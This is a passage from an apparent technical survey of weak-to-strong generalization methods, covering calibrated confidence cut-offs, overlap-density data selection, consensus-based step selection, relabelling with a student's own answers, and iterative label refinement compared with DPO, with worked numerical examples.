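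The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. In the chess example, this reduces δ from 0.1 to about 0.00003 and raises the margin at the chosen cut-off from 0.049 to 0.104, which alone exceeds the 10 per cent target. In their appendix, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the lowest corrected bound at any cut-off was about 0.151, so no cut-off passed. The cut-off of 0.895 was chosen without the correction, so its formal guarantee is weaker, although the error rate in the separate pool stayed below the target in every configuration they ran.

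They suggest either testing only about 100 cut-offs or choosing the cut-off on one part of the gold sample and checking it on the other. With Hoeffding's inequality, the cut-off of 0.895 would still fail under either approach. Testing 100 candidates gives a margin of 0.085 and a bound of roughly 0.135. Splitting the sample in half leaves about 237 gold labels above the cut-off for the check, which gives a margin of 0.070 and a bound of about 0.12. With the exact binomial calculation, the cut-off would pass under either approach if about 5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

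### When the data shift

The guarantee covers only the pool from which the developer drew the gold sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of the film reviews above a cut-off are sarcastic, and that the supervisor mislabels 60 per cent of the sarcastic reviews and 3 per cent of the others. The overall error rate is about 6 per cent, below a 10 per cent target. If 20 per cent of the reviews above the same cut-off in the next batch are sarcastic, the error rate rises to about 14 per cent, although the supervisor and the scores work as before.

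Changing the supervisor or its prompt can also invalidate a cut-off, because the same score may then correspond to a different error rate. The chess test covered none of these changes, since the gold sample and the separate pool both came from Lichess puzzles. If people can give gold labels only for the easier cases, the sample is not random and the bound does not apply to the harder ones.

### Fixed percentile, fixed budget or calibrated cut-off

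Keeping a fixed percentage is the simplest choice and requires no gold labels. Guo and Yang, for example, kept half of their questions. But the purity of the kept labels then depends on the supervisor's accuracy. In chess, Qwen3-0.6B labelled only about 7 per cent of puzzles correctly, so the best half of its labels would be at most 14 per cent correct even with a perfect ranking. If the supervisor were right 95 per cent of the time, keeping half would discard mostly correct labels.

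Using a fixed budget means keeping a set number of labels, such as the 50,000 puzzles in the chess experiments. This makes training compute predictable and allows fair comparisons between selection methods. Enlarging the pool should also improve purity, since the filter has more good labels to choose from. But choosing a sensible budget may require gold labels, as it did in the world-knowledge and mathematics experiments.

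A calibrated cut-off controls the error rate and lets the number of labels vary. It adapts to the quality of the supervisor, but it may keep few labels or none. The target error rate is also somewhat arbitrary. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels, the best of the three cut-offs had an error rate of 15 per cent, so a 10 per cent target would have ruled it out.

Developers with few gold labels can combine these approaches by first setting a budget for how many weak labels to keep, then checking a random sample of the kept labels. This tests only one cut-off, so it needs no correction for multiple tests, and it uses no gold labels on examples the filter has dropped. If the error rate is too high, they can enlarge the pool or reduce the budget, then check a fresh sample.

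## Choosing examples that contain both easy and hard patterns

Purity and retention count all correct labels equally, but correct labels often differ in how useful they are. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, OLMo2-13B scored well below its gold-label result even though 93 per cent of its filtered labels were correct. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue that the most useful examples contain two patterns that indicate the right answer, an easy one that the supervisor can use and a hard one that only the student can use.

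### How an easy label can teach a hard pattern

Suppose a supervisor judges film reviews only by plain words such as "terrible" and "superb", and cannot recognise dry irony. These three reviews are all negative:

| Review | Plain sign | Ironic sign | Supervisor's label | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible acting, terrible script." | Yes | No | Negative, confident | Easy-only |
| "Terrible. By the second hour I had counted every ceiling tile." | Yes | Yes | Negative, confident | Overlap |
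| "By the second hour I had counted every ceiling tile." | No | Yes | A guess | Hard-only |

The supervisor labels the overlap review correctly because of the word "terrible", but the student trains on the whole review. If many overlap reviews combine a plain complaint with a dry remark about boredom, the student can learn that such remarks also go with negative labels. It can then classify hard-only reviews correctly, although the supervisor could only guess their labels. Overlap density is the share of overlap examples in the pool.

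A model cannot learn this from easy-only reviews because they contain no irony. Hard-only reviews contain irony, but their labels are nearly random. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the factor (1 − 2*e*)² is zero, so no number of such labels would help. The number of overlap examples, rather than the size of the pool, therefore limits learning of the hard pattern.

This account holds only if both patterns point to the same answer and the student learns the hard one. The first condition fails for a review that calls a film "a superb cure for insomnia", where "superb" suggests praise but the irony means the opposite. The supervisor would confidently label the review positive, which would teach the student to read the irony as praise. The second condition can fail on the overlap review, because the word "terrible" already explains the label and a student could fit the data while ignoring the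 ceiling tiles.

### The error bound and its assumptions

Shin and colleagues adapt the neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues to bound the student's error on hard-only examples. Within one class, the bound is

student's error ≤ ε + *d* − 2*c*ε*a*

where

- ε is the supervisor's error rate on hard-only examples.
- *d* is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor on those examples.
- *a* is the share of correctly labelled overlap examples on which the student agrees with the label and gives nearly all their neighbours the same answer.
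- *c* is the expansion from that theory. Here, the neighbours of any sizeable share *s* of the correctly labelled overlap examples must include more than *c* × *s* of the mislabelled hard-only ones.

With two possible answers, a student that corrects a share *u* of the supervisor's mistakes has an error of exactly ε + *d* − 2ε*u*, because each correction adds to the disagreement *d* but removes an error. The student gives neighbouring examples the same answer, so its correct answers on overlap examples carry over to the mislabelled examples near them. This makes *u* at least *c* × *a*, which gives the bound.

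Suppose that, on hard-only examples, the supervisor is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the student disagrees with it 36 per cent of the time. If *a* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.9, the student's error on these examples is at most 0.4 + 0.36 − 0.684, or 7.6 per cent.

The proof assumes that every example belongs to one of the three types. It also assumes that the supervisor is equally accurate on easy-only and overlap examples, which rules out the insomnia review. The supervisor's error rate on hard-only examples must be at least as high as on the other two types, but no more than 50 per cent. Checking these assumptions on real data requires gold labels and a way to identify the types.

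The theorem describes how overlap examples can help if they lie close to the supervisor's mistakes, but overlap density does not appear in the bound, and the theorem doesn't give the number of overlap examples a student needs. The claim that more overlap leads to a better student therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### Detecting overlap examples

Datasets don't come with marks for easy and hard patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate the types from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between examples:

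1. The supervisor labels the pool and gives a probability for each label.
2. The method sorts these probabilities and looks for a change point, a place where their statistical pattern shifts. Examples at or below it count as hard-only.
3. Each remaining example gets an overlap score, which is its greatest similarity to any hard-only example.
4. The method looks for a change point in the overlap scores. Examples at or above it count as overlap, and the rest as easy-only.

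In the theory, similarity is the absolute value of the inner product of two lists of features. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for the plain sign and one for the ironic sign. A hard-only review is then (0, 1), an easy-only review is (1, 0) and an overlap review is (1, 1). The hard-only review has a similarity of 0 to the easy-only review and 1 to the overlap review. The absolute value matters because the same pattern can point in opposite directions in positive and negative reviews.

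For real data, Shin and colleagues used absolute cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of the feature vectors, and usually took the features from a network's last layer. They chose this measure after trying several alternatives, including averages and Euclidean distance. They prove, for a simple mixture of bell-shaped clusters, that an easy-only example rarely outscores an overlap one when the hard pattern is strong. Such mistakes become more likely as noise and the number of features grow.

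The method handles confident errors badly. The supervisor labels "a superb cure for insomnia" as praise with high confidence, so the review passes step 2 as an example with an easy pattern. Its irony may make it similar to the hard-only reviews, and step 4 would then select it as an overlap example. The detector is meant to find correct labels near hard cases, but it can also select the supervisor's confident mistakes on those cases.

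### Choosing between data sources

A developer who can collect unlabelled examples from several places would want the source with the most overlap, but has to sample each source to estimate it. Shin and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The developer samples one batch from every source, and then in each round samples from the source with the highest value of

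estimated overlap density + √(2 ln *T* / *n*)

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of batches already drawn from that source. The second term is a bonus for sources with few draws, whose estimates are still uncertain.

Suppose *T* is 25. One source has an estimated density of 0.60 after 10 draws, and another has 0.45 after 2 draws.

| Source | Estimated density | Draws | Bonus | Total |
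|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | √(6.438/10) = 0.80 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 2 | √(6.438/2) = 1.79 | 2.24 |

The developer samples source B next, despite its lower estimate. If neither estimate changed, the rule would divide 25 draws roughly 15 to 10, which is not much better than an even split. With densities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would divide them 21 to 4. The rule therefore helps most when the sources differ greatly.

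Shin and colleagues prove that the gap between the best source's density and the average density of the collected data shrinks over more rounds. For two sources and 25 rounds, however, the main term in their proof is about 1. Two densities can't differ by more than 1, so the proof puts no useful limit on the gap for a run this short.

A test of the rule on language datasets split each pool into two artificial sources, with detected overlap of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. On Amazon product reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on the chosen data did better than students trained on randomly sampled sources, averaged over 20 runs. The gains were small, and on the Amazon reviews the plotted accuracies for both strategies span only about one percentage point. The rule's detector was also used to create the two sources, so this experiment doesn't show whether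 the method would help choose between real sources, such as two websites.

In the blog post *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, Shin (2025) suggests that putting the choice of data sources above all else may prove crucial for advanced systems. The results so far are too modest to support that much emphasis.

### Experiments on real and synthetic data

Shin and colleagues ran their main experiments on 19 language datasets. They used labels from a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to train a linear probe on Llama3-8B, which means they trained only an output layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. For each dataset, they ran the detector on the weakly labelled pool and built training sets of equal size in which the share of examples detected as overlap ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Llama3-8B's accuracy generally rose with that share.

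Repeating the experiment on nine datasets from WRENCH, a collection of tasks with labelling rules, produced a similar trend. A statistical model combined the rules into labels, and a small neural network was the student. The trend also appeared, with more noise, when the student was a set of decision trees. Overlap examples that a neural network had identified were useful for the decision trees too, which suggests that overlap is partly a property of the data and not just of one model.

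Shin and colleagues sort the results into three regimes:

- With low overlap, or a very noisy detector, the student does worse than its supervisor.
- With medium overlap, it does about as well or slightly better.
- With high overlap, it approaches the strong ceiling.

The paper illustrates each regime with selected datasets and plots the rest in the appendices. It does not report how many datasets failed to show the effect, and says the trend holds "in general" for the language datasets and "in many tasks" for WRENCH. The regimes also make the account hard to refute, because a student's poor performance could be explained by too little overlap or poor detection, and nobody can observe either directly on real data.

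The detector was unstable on some datasets. On IMDb film reviews, it marked an average of 4,485 out of 10,000 examples as overlap, but the standard deviation over repeated runs was 2,621. On the 19 language datasets, the standard deviation was at most about 105.

Synthetic data allow a cleaner test because the researchers know each example's type. Shin and colleagues generated examples with 20 easy and 20 hard features and hid the hard features from the supervisor by setting them to zero, so it could only guess on hard-only examples. Students trained on more overlap examples improved mainly on hard-only test cases, as the account predicts. Adding easy-only examples did not help on these cases, and adding hard-only examples failed because their labels were too noisy.

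The synthetic experiments also tested the effect of errors in detecting overlap examples. Replacing some overlap examples with hard-only ones clearly lowered the student's performance. Replacing some with easy-only ones had little effect at first, but performance fell considerably once these made up 30 per cent or more of the training set. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the student relying too much on the easy features. The result supports the concern that a student may fail to learn the hard pattern when an easy one already explains most labels.

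### Detected overlap and the supervisor's confidence

A simpler explanation for the results on real data is that the detector works as an ordinary confidence filter. It never counts a low-confidence label as overlap, so all such labels go into the comparison group. Raising the share of detected overlap therefore also raises the supervisor's average confidence, and probably the accuracy of the labels.

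Shin and colleagues report counts that show how large this problem is. In the table, "confident" means above the first change point.

| Dataset | Overlap | Easy-only | Hard-only | Share of confident labels marked as overlap | Share of the comparison group with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 3,850 | 744 | 407 | 84% | 35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3,125 | 984 | 892 | 76% | 48% |
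| SciQ (science questions) | 2,240 | 831 | 1,767 | 73% | 68% |
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 1,545 | 499 | 2,957 | 76% | 86% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 1,976 | 296 | 2,729 | 87% | 90% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 663 | 1,808 | 2,529 | 27% | 58% |

In 15 of the 19 language datasets, low-confidence labels made up most of the comparison group, with a median share of 68 per cent. On Anthropic's preference data, moving from no overlap to full overlap mostly meant replacing low-confidence labels with confident ones. A student model would probably improve from that change even if hard patterns had no effect.

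The detector also marked most confident labels as overlap in 17 of the 19 datasets, with a median of 73 per cent. Keeping only the detected overlap would therefore often give nearly the same training set as keeping every confident label. PAWS is an exception because the similarity step removed almost three quarters of its confident labels.

A better test would compare overlap examples with easy-only examples of equal confidence. A developer could train one student on each set and measure both students' accuracy on cases where the supervisor was unsure. If the account is right, the student trained on overlap examples should do better on those cases, even if the two sets of labels are equally accurate. The synthetic experiments come close to this comparison, but their data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

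The idea can still help choose among labels that have already passed a filter. A strict confidence cut-off tends to keep the clearest examples, whereas the similarity step favours confidently labelled examples that resemble the doubtful ones. This could preserve some of the difficulty that ordinary filtering removes, if those labels are correct.

### Combining agreement between supervisors and neighbours

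Shin and colleagues leave reasoning and other generative tasks to future work. DC-W2S, a March 2026 method from Chan and colleagues, uses related ideas to choose training examples for a student that judges reasoning about genes step by step, known as a process reward model. A typical question is whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells affects the activity of another gene, ARCN1.

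The training data consist of 351,000 solutions by Qwen3-4B, with more than 4.2 million steps. Six weak supervisors label each step as correct or incorrect. Three are versions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that are given different background information and judge the step directly. The other three are smaller models that continue the solution from that step eight times and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right final answer. The majority vote becomes the weak label.

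All six supervisors use the true final answer, so the method needs gold labels for the questions, though not for the steps. This setting is therefore quite different from one where nobody can check the outcome. The largest supervisor is also bigger than the student, which starts from Qwen3-4B.

The method computes two scores for each step. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' labels, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Six matching labels give 1, a five-to-one vote gives 0.86 and an even split gives 0.75. Neighbourhood-consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Some versions also require those steps to concern similar genes.

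The neighbourhood-consensus score measures whether the supervisors find a given kind of step easy to judge. Unlike the cut statistic, it does not compare a step's label with those of its neighbours, so a step labelled "correct" can get a high score even if all its neighbours are labelled "incorrect", as long as the supervisors agreed on those neighbours.

Cut-offs on the two scores divide the steps into four groups, and DC-W2S uses these groups to choose whole solutions:

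1. For each group, it ranks the solutions by how densely they contain steps from that group.
2. It works out each group's share in the solutions selected so far, and finds the group furthest below 25 per cent.
3. It adds the unused solution with the highest density of steps from that group.
4. It updates the shares and repeats until the set reaches the chosen size.

For example, if the current shares were 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent, the next solution chosen would be the one richest in steps from the last group. The rule is designed to produce a set in which the supervisors disagree on about half of the steps, so it keeps difficult material that an ordinary filter, designed to keep only steps with high scores, would tend to remove.

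### Results of dual-consensus selection

Chan and colleagues tested the reward model by having it pick the best of eight solutions to each question. The table compares training on the full set with training on 100,000 selected solutions. The two selected sets differ in the gene data used to find neighbours, which is either images of cells or protein sequences. Scores are F1, which balances missed effects against false alarms.

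| Test | Full set | Selected, cell images | Selected, protein sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cell type, solutions by Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | about 64.5 | not reported |
| New cell type, solutions by rbio1 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| All four cell types, solutions by rbio1 | 73.7 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Different task, linking gene variants to disease | 87.4 | 88.9 | 89.1 |

Training on the selected sets nearly matched training on the full set with less than a third of the solutions, so selection reduces training compute. It does not reduce labelling, because the method labels every step before choosing. The evidence that selection improves the student is weaker, since the gain on the new cell type was about half a point and the full set did better when another model, rbio1, wrote the solutions.

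The gain on the disease task is also small, with accuracy rising from 83.45 to 84.48 per cent with the cell-image version. These percentages fit a test of 290 questions, so the difference is three questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that the full set contains noise that harms transfer to new tasks, but three questions are too few to establish this. They report no result for a random set of 100,000 solutions, which would show how much the selection rule contributes.

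The experiment with dropping labels inside each solution used the same four groups. These are its average scores on the new cell type.

| Labels used in training | Alone | Together with the labels that passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 63.4 | |
| Supervisors agree, neighbours unreliable | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Supervisors disagree, neighbours reliable | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| Failed both tests | 52.4 | 64.2 |

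This is a rough check on the overlap account. A label resembles an overlap example if the supervisors agree on it but disagree on the steps around it, because it is a trusted label close to hard cases. If such labels were especially valuable, adding them should have helped most. They added 0.8 points, the same as labels that failed both tests, while disputed labels with reliable neighbours added 1.3. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differ in size and the scores differ from those in the overlap detector, but it does not favour overlap examples.

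The results also depend on how the method finds neighbours. On the disease task, when the method used cell images, labels that passed both tests trained a better student than labels that failed both (87.8 against 85.8). When it used protein sequences, the labels that passed trained the worse student (86.1 against 89.5). Chan and colleagues recommend checking the choice of neighbours for each task.

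The theory assumes that neighbouring steps have the same true label, at least where the student answers consistently. Written reasoning can easily break this assumption. For example, "gene A activates gene B" and "gene A represses gene B" are almost identical as text, but at most one of them is right in a given case.

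## Replacing weak labels with the student's own answers

The student is the more capable model, so it can sometimes supply a correct answer that the supervisor never gave, which choosing among weak labels cannot do. Relabelling with the student's answers helps only if the developer can tell when the student is more likely to be right than the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues built a simple form of this into the training loss. On a task with two possible answers, 0 and 1, the student trains towards

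target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

with α usually at 0.5. If the supervisor gives answer 1 a probability of 0.2 and the student currently answers 1, the target is 0.6. At α = 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer, or at worst is neutral, and the weak label only affects how strongly. The student therefore gets this support whether or not it knows the answer.

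### Using the student's answer when it probably knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hao Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses the student's answer only when a classifier predicts that it is correct. The classifier resembles a trust function, but it evaluates the student instead of the supervisor.

1. The student answers questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with gold labels, and the developer marks each answer right or wrong.
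2. The student gets an extra output layer and learns to predict, from the question, whether it will answer correctly. The paper calls this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".
3. The student scores the questions in the weakly labelled pool. If P(IK) is above 0.8, its own answer becomes the label.
4. Below 0.8, the weak label stays, but the method moves it slightly towards the labels of similar examples.
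5. The student trains on the resulting labels and continues to train the classifier on ARC at the same time.

The adjustment in step 4 is called graph smoothing:

new label = α × weak label + (1 − α) × Σ *a*ⱼ × labelⱼ

*a*ⱼ = exp(*z*·*z*ⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*·*z*ₖ/τ)

Here *z* is the student's last-layer representation of the example, and the sums run over the current batch of 32 examples. Each labelⱼ is the student's answer if P(IK) is high for that example and the weak label otherwise. The weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1 and are largest for the most similar examples. The paper sets α to 0.9 and τ to 0.1.

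Suppose a weak label gives a candidate answer a 0.48 probability of being right, and the weighted average for similar examples is 0.9. The new label is 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.52, so the favoured answer changes. If the weak label had been 0.40, the result would be 0.45 and the answer would stay the same. Even if the similar examples are unanimous, they can reverse a label only if it lies between about 0.44 and 0.56, so smoothing leaves confident errors in place.

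### Results and ablations

Hao Lang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (questions about everyday situations). They turned each into a task of judging whether a proposed answer is right. The student was Qwen-14B. The table gives accuracy and PGR in per cent.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Naive | Best alternative loss | Selective | Gold | PGR, naive | PGR, selective |
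|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 46.0 | 64.8 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 14.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 44.8 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 17.6 | 40.7 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 44.6 |

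Selective training did best in all six settings. Its lead over the best of five alternative losses ranged from a negligible 0.06 points to 2.35 points, both on BoolQ, where the lead was larger with the weaker supervisor. The loss from Burns and colleagues, one of the five, left the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ when the supervisor was GPT-2, with a PGR of −10.8 per cent. This is plausibly because the loss reinforced the student's answers when many of them were wrong.

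The comparison gives the selective method an advantage, because only that method used the gold labels from ARC. An ablation, which removes parts of the method, indicates how much these labels mattered. Its results are PGRs with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor.

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Smoothing only, no classifier | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
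| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Student's answers used, no smoothing | 67.0 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

Training the classifier alongside the main task, without replacing any labels, gave about three quarters of the full gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on gold-labelled questions. The evidence that relabelling itself helps is clearest on CosmosQA.

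The choice of gold-labelled dataset made little difference. Training the classifier on CosmosQA or Winogrande (a set of commonsense puzzles) instead of ARC changed accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ by at most 0.8 points. But the classifier's ranking got much worse on harder tasks.

| Test questions | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
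| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Hao Lang and colleagues describe the classifier's generalisation as decent, including from easy to hard tasks. That is fair for the two reading tasks, but its AUC of 0.48 on mathematics is no better than chance. A developer who relied on it on mathematics would replace weak labels with student answers more or less at random.

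### Letting a weak judge choose between two answers

Some weak labels are whole demonstrations, such as a worked solution or a piece of code, and a supervisor may find it easier to compare two of these than to write one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use such comparisons to improve the dataset:

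1. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tunes a separate student on each half.
2. Each student writes new answers to the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. A weak judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration for that prompt.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one. At most 15 per cent of the dataset can change in one round. If the judge accepts more than that, the method takes the replacements in which the judge is most confident.
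5. The developer trains a fresh student, starting from the pretrained model, on the whole updated dataset. The next round starts from the same dataset.

The split keeps each student from relabelling the examples it trained on, where it would mostly repeat the mistakes in their labels. But the halves are fully separate only in the first round. After that, some labels in one half come from a student trained on the other, so errors can pass between the halves.

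The main experiments used small language models in place of people. One copy of the small model was trained on gold demonstrations and then wrote the weak ones. Another copy, the judge, was trained to prefer gold demonstrations to poor outputs from earlier in the first copy's training. The judge evaluated only new answers that differed in substance, such as those with a different final number in mathematics or a different result when the code ran.

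### How good the judge must be

Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. The real threshold depends on how often the student is right where the label is wrong, and the reverse. Suppose *g* examples have a wrong label and a correct new answer, *l* examples have a correct label and a wrong new answer, and the judge chooses correctly with probability *j*. Ignoring the cap, the number of correct labels changes by

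*jg* − (1 − *j*)*l*

which is positive when *j* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In the earlier example, where the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the student 90 per cent, *g* is 18 and *l* is 8, so any judge that is right more than 31 per cent of the time improves the labels. On the rare topic, *g* is 12 and *l* is 32, so the judge has to be right more than 73 per cent of the time. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would improve the labels overall but make them worse on the rare topic.

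### Results in mathematics, SQL and instruction-following

Ye and colleagues compared refinement with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods started from a student trained on the weak demonstrations and used the same weak judge. The tasks were GSM8K, BIRD (writing database queries in SQL) and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse. The SaferPaca score is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to reference answers.

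| Task | Supervisor → student | Approximate range of plotted scores, both methods, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B | 35 to 38.5% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 70B | 66 to 72% |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B → Llama 3 70B | 36 to 44% |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B | 59 to 67% |

Refinement did better than DPO in all four settings. DPO gave little or no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. Given the ranges, refinement can have added at most about 3.5 points in the smaller mathematics experiment and at most about 8 in SQL and instruction-following.

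On GSM8K, the demonstrations also became steadily more accurate from round to round. When the judge could see the correct answers, the demonstrations came close to or exceeded the accuracy of a student trained on gold labels. This suggests the judge was a major limit on progress.

The judge was also necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of labels in each round without any comparison, the student got worse. This is surprising, since the students generally beat their supervisors on new prompts. The paper suggests the cause may have been model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own outputs degrades it, but does not establish this.

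### Why DPO failed on the same feedback

DPO penalises the student for moving away from its starting point, and the setting β controls the strength of the penalty. Ye and colleagues varied β on GSM8K with three judges: a perfect judge with access to the correct answers, the weak judge, and an even mixture of the two. Weaker penalties worked better with the perfect judge, but weak penalties lowered accuracy with the weak judge, where only a narrow range of fairly strong penalties helped.

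The likely reason is overoptimisation. A student that can change a lot learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including answers it overrates. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also keeps the student close to the starting model, which has already learned the supervisor's errors and would have to change a lot to correct them.

Refinement avoids this conflict because each new student starts from the pretrained model. After one round, the refined students had already moved further from the original student than the DPO students had. A bad comparison also does less damage because it adds one wrong demonstration to the dataset, and the student may not learn that error, just as it doesn't learn some of the supervisor's errors.

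Refinement requires more training, since every round needs two students for relabelling and a third to use the result. The experiments also do not show whether other preference methods, such as those that train a separate reward model, would fail in the same way.

### A study with hurried people

People and small models make different mistakes, so Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with paid workers. The workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. They then made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, with 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. The student was Llama 3 70B.

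One worker, asked to explain what a random forest is, described an unmapped forest in nature. The student's answer described the machine-learning method, and the worker comparing the two answers chose the student's.

Refinement improved the student in both rounds and finished ahead of DPO, which improved slowly with a strong penalty and quickly with a weak one before stalling. All plotted scores were between about 40 and 50 per cent, so the gain was again no more than about 10 points. The test was slightly unfair to some DPO runs, because the workers compared answers only from the version with β = 0.1, and the runs with other settings reused those comparisons.

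In over 20 per cent of comparisons, the workers were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better. The study capped replacements at 10 per cent, so at most 100 demonstrations changed in a round. The workers chose the student's answers less often in the second round, either because those answers had become harder to judge or because they were no longer clearly better. Ye and colleagues note that the overall pattern resembled their simulations with a reliable judge, so people probably found these comparisons fairly easy. The study provides little evidence about tasks that people cannot judge even with plenty of time.

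### How a student confirms its own mistakes

Training on a student's own answers can make the next student more confident in the same mistakes. Suppose a student gives a sarcastic, negative review a 0.7 probability of being positive. If the developer trains the next student on the label "positive", that student may give a probability of 0.9. A confidence filter with a threshold of 0.8 would then accept a label it had previously rejected. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls this kind of overfitting to a network's own wrong labels confirmation bias.

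Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the effect in a language model. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and trained it on its own unchecked answers, repeating the process for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. But its confidence rose, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. A filter that kept only that fifth would have let through about 50 per cent more errors than before the training. Training on only the more confident half of the answers made the overconfidence worse, although the researchers ran that version just once.

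This sharpening is not inevitable. If a model trains on answers drawn exactly from its own distribution *p*, the expected update is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The pushes towards different answers cancel on average. In the experiment, most of the sharpening came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling method that drops unlikely words. With one pass over exact samples, the model's entropy on its own answers stayed flat, again in a single run. Most relabelling methods do not meet this condition, because they keep one preferred answer per question.

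Training a student on its own answers can even improve its accuracy when the errors in the original labels are random. The first round of training averages out much of the noise, so the student's predictions are more accurate than the labels it was trained on. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves this improvement for a setting with randomly corrupted labels and argues that retraining works best when the classes are well separated. In one illustration, retraining raised accuracy from 89 to 97.67 per cent.

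*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies language models that train by reinforcement learning on the majority vote of their own answers. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction. Flipping up to 30 per cent of gold labels at random left the direction of training unchanged, while rewards that favoured one kind of answer on every question did worse. Gold labels still gave the better final model.

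Even with random errors, too many rounds can do harm. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study linear regression with more parameters than examples. The initial model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the original noise but also forgets some of the signal. For data with one dominant direction, which carries the whole signal, the expected squared error after *t* rounds is the sum of

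forgotten signal: *r*²*s*(1 − (*s*/(*s* + τ))^(*t*+1))²

and a noise term *V*ₜ, where

*V*ₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τ*r*²*s*^(2*t*+1)/(*s* + τ)^(2*t*+2)

and *V*₀ = σ²/τ + τ*sr*²/(*s* + τ)². Here *s* is the variance along the dominant direction, *r*² is the strength of the signal, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and τ is the ratio of parameters to examples, minus 1 (not the temperature in graph smoothing). With *s* = 25, *r*² = 1, σ² = 4 and twice as many parameters as examples, the formulas give these errors:

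| Rounds of self-training | Forgotten signal | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here, and ten undo most of the benefit. Wu and colleagues also give a way to estimate the best stopping point from the training data, but their method relies on the linear model's assumptions.

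### A proof that refinement can miss its target

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that one form of relabelling keeps some error no matter how many labels it produces. In this form, the developer shows the strong model a question with its weak label, or several such pairs as examples, and asks for a new answer.

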